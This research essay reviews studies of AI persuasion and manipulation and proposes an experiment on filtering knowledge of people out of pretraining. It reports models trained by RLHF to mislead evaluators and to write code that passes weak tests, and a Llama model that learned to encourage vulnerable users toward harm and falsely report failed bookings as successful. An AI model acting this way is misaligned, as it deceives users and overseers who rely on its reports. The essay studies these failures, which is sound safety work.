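Political persuasion is not necessarily manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to separate the two in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. In their experiments, 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some read cards that favoured one option, and others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to promote an option. One version of these instructions also required manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency.

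In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30% of its replies when told to, and in 9% when given only the goal. Yet people changed their policy views and their willingness to sign a petition about equally often in both conditions. The explicit instructions did make a difference on some measures in finance and health, so the techniques were sometimes useful. In the policy experiments, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and disparaging a group of people with more. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear because people were already resisting.

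### Persuading without working out what someone thinks

A persuader can ignore textbook techniques and still rely on theory of mind. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a game to test for this. The persuader wants the other player to choose a particular one of three policies, and knows all their effects. The other player knows only some of them. Revealing two particular facts will win the other player over, but revealing everything will lead them to a policy the persuader doesn't want. The persuader therefore has to find out what the other player knows and values, then choose what to say.

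Moore and colleagues compared people and o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, as persuaders against three kinds of opponent. The persuader could see this information from the start in half the games, and it was hidden in the rest. The figures are the share of games in which the persuader succeeded.

| Opponent | o3, hidden | o3, visible | People, hidden | People, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that responds only to relevant facts | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
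| People playing an assigned role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own views | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When o3 had to discover what its opponent thought, it did no better than chance against the program. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. The same approach worked on human opponents, who volunteered information and were open to arguments the program would have ignored.

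Seeing the other player's views seems to have helped o3 greatly in the last experiment, although that result comes from only 41 games and weakens when the researchers change which games they exclude. The apparent benefit is larger than that of personalisation in the political experiments, possibly because saying too much hurts a persuader in this game, which makes it more valuable to know what to leave out.

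Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning around their mental states. They acknowledge that weak planning or memory could also explain its failure against the program. Models have improved since o3, so its poor score is not a reliable guide to current models.

### Psychology or fluency?

Current models seem to persuade people largely by quickly producing many relevant claims in good prose, and less by using special psychological knowledge. A filter that removed only research on persuasion and cognitive biases, as Skladany proposes, would therefore probably leave most of this ability intact.

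Every model in these experiments had learned from enormous amounts of human text, so the results don't show that a system could persuade people without any knowledge of them. Arguing for a housing policy takes knowledge that people care about rent, and that an example from a nearby city sounds more relevant than one from the other side of the world. Telling a model to use or avoid moral appeals changes how it uses its knowledge of people but doesn't remove any. Similarly, o3 may have failed to work out what a particular opponent thought, but it still had knowledge of what people in general find convincing.

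A system trained on proofs, measurements and bare code would lack both the prose and the facts about society, so it would be a very poor political campaigner. It might be more persuasive about engineering, where it can produce claims from what it knows. An engineer who receives 37 technical claims in a few minutes may be no better at checking them than a voter is at checking political claims. Limiting the length and speed of the system's explanations could be a useful protection whatever it knows about people.

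### Learning weaknesses from choices

A system can also learn from people's behavior how to influence them. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes programs that steered people's choices without using language or learning from human text.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes received a reward. The program decided in advance which square would give a reward in each round, and its goal was to make people prefer one of them. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply put every reward on that square.

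They first trained a small neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the task, and used reinforcement learning to train the program against this simulated player. When 157 new people played against the program, they chose its preferred square 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. The program rewarded its preferred square early on, then assigned rewards to the other square in rounds when people were unlikely to choose it, so they rarely saw those rewards.

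This success depended on information about humans specifically. The researchers had trained another version against a standard learning algorithm, and it steered that algorithm to the target option 73% of the time. Against the simulated human player, its rate fell to 58%, compared with 76% for the version trained on human data. General knowledge of how a learner responds to rewards therefore provided less than a third of the advantage over an even split. In chess, by contrast, Leela's success against grandmasters shows that a general expectation of mistakes can be enough.

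In a second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. Changing only the timing of the rare shapes raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7, even though the program received no information about how the individual was doing. The third task was a ten-round investment game. The person could send money to the program, the amount was tripled, and the program decided how much to return. A version trained to maximise its own earnings learned to build trust and then betray it, without any concept of either, by returning a lot at first, then less, and nothing in the last round. A version trained to make the earnings equal used the same kind of influence to produce a fairer result.

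Dezfouli and colleagues' programs needed a model of a human player, so their results fit the claim that a system must know people to exploit them, but they also show how little knowledge may be enough. The simulated player had at most ten internal units. If each of the 484 people made 100 choices between two squares, their choices amount to about 48,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes. A developer who had filtered trillions of tokens could undo part of that work by letting the system train on a small log of its users' clicks.

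However, the researchers supplied the goal, and their programs had very few options in each round. They considered training a program directly on people impractical because it would need too many attempts. A system that had to discover persuasive sentences by trial and error would have vastly more options, so it would probably need far more data or some prior knowledge of language.

### Learning from approval

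Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for a similar effect in ordinary post-training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They gave a model long passages with questions, and it had to choose an answer to each question and argue for it. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

After training for approval, the model's answers were hardly more accurate, but the evaluators accepted them more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment and from 47% to 70% in another. The model had learned to select or invent evidence and to make false arguments more consistent. Kumar and Garrabrant feared this effect in their transport example.

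The programming experiment is more relevant to a system without human models. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators usually checked a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, with no human ratings in this stage. The resulting programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. The share of faulty programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

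The model's earlier training on text and code written by people may have contributed, but it could earn the reward without knowing that evaluators existed. Any system trained against a weak test will tend to produce work that passes the test and fails elsewhere, which will mislead anyone who relies on similar tests. Removing knowledge of humans would do little about this, but more thorough tests would help.

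Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers by examining the model's internal activity. Their method did no better than chance, although it was almost perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. This gives some support to Garrabrant's doubts about distinguishing manipulation from ordinary work by inspection.

### Finding the susceptible users

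Feedback from users can teach a model whom to mislead as well as how. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to get approval from simulated users. In one setting, it acted as a therapist for simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Most approved of sensible advice, but a few approved of encouragement to do the harmful thing.

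Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from what they wrote and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else good advice. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely changed. In another setting, a booking tool always failed, and the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of their trips.

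Other language models, rather than real people, produced the users' messages and ratings. Real users might be harder to read or quicker to complain. The 2% figure also depends on susceptible users giving some sign of it in their messages.

The Llama model had already learned from pretraining how dependent people write and what a reassuring reply sounds like. Feedback then taught it that reassuring these users was rewarded. Only about 200 of 10,000 conversations would be with susceptible users, which may be enough for a model that can already interpret their messages but would be far too few for a system that also had to learn the language from those conversations.

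Leaving human knowledge out of pretraining could therefore slow this kind of learning considerably, even if it did not prevent it. The developer would also have to keep user ratings and conversations out of later training. If the system learned only from laboratory results, it would have little chance to learn which users were easy to please.

### Harms that need no human model

Manipulation is only one way an AI system can cause harm. Wen and colleagues cite a boat in a video game that learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly, because this earned more points than playing as its designers intended. The boat exploited a faulty reward without misleading anyone. Wen and colleagues point out that such failures are often easier to stop, because people can see that the result is bad and reject it. That protection is weaker if the system controls a chemical plant or acts faster than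 anyone can check.

Breaking into computers is another example. A system that knew little about people would be worse at break-ins that depend on them, such as guessing a common password or sending a misleading email. But a system trained on bare code could still learn to find flaws in how programs handle memory, and exploiting those flaws doesn't require knowing what the programmer was thinking.

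A model could also do this kind of damage while trying to complete its task. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills in a simulation, but a configuration error connects the model to the internet. If the model treats everything it finds as part of the test, it may break into a real company's systems without deceiving anyone. A science system with internet access could make the same mistake, so it would need secure containment no matter how little it knew about its operators.

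### A direct comparison

None of these experiments compares the manipulative ability of two matched models, one trained with knowledge of people and the other without it. It is therefore unknown how much manipulation risk a developer would remove by leaving human minds and society out of a model's training.

Researchers could measure how much manipulation risk filtering removes by training two models of the same size with the same computing power, and removing text about people from the data of only one. A third model, trained with an equal amount of unrelated text removed, would show how much of any difference came from losing data in general. Persuasion would be better tested on engineering or mathematics problems that all three models could solve about equally well than on politics, where the filtered model would fail through ignorance of the subject.

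Each model would recommend a solution and defend it to human reviewers who did not know which model it was. Researchers would give the models both correct and incorrect solutions to defend, and compare how often the reviewers accepted each kind. A model would be explaining well if it made reviewers accept more correct solutions, but misleading them if it made them accept more incorrect ones. Some reviews should limit all the models to the same length, speed and number of claims, to separate the effect of knowing about people from the effect of producing more argument.

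Detecting a large difference between two models would not take many reviews. If one model got 41% of its incorrect solutions accepted and another got 65%, about 65 independent reviews of incorrect solutions per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a gap of five percentage points would take about 1,500 per model.

Training would cost more. An ordinary model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, is already persuasive and moved opinions by about 6 points in the 2025 experiments. Training one takes roughly 32 times as much computing power as training one of the models in *Alignment Pretraining*, which cost about $35,000 each. At the same price for computing, each model would cost about $1.1 million, plus the cost of labelling the data. If the filter had removed too much prose, the filtered model might also need a simple artificial language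 to explain its solutions.

The researchers should then let the models learn from the reviewers' decisions and repeat the test after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 reviews. Like a relearning test, this would show how quickly the filtered model caught up. If it began far behind but caught up within a few hundred reviews, leaving knowledge of people out of pretraining would protect a developer only while the system did not learn from the people checking its work.
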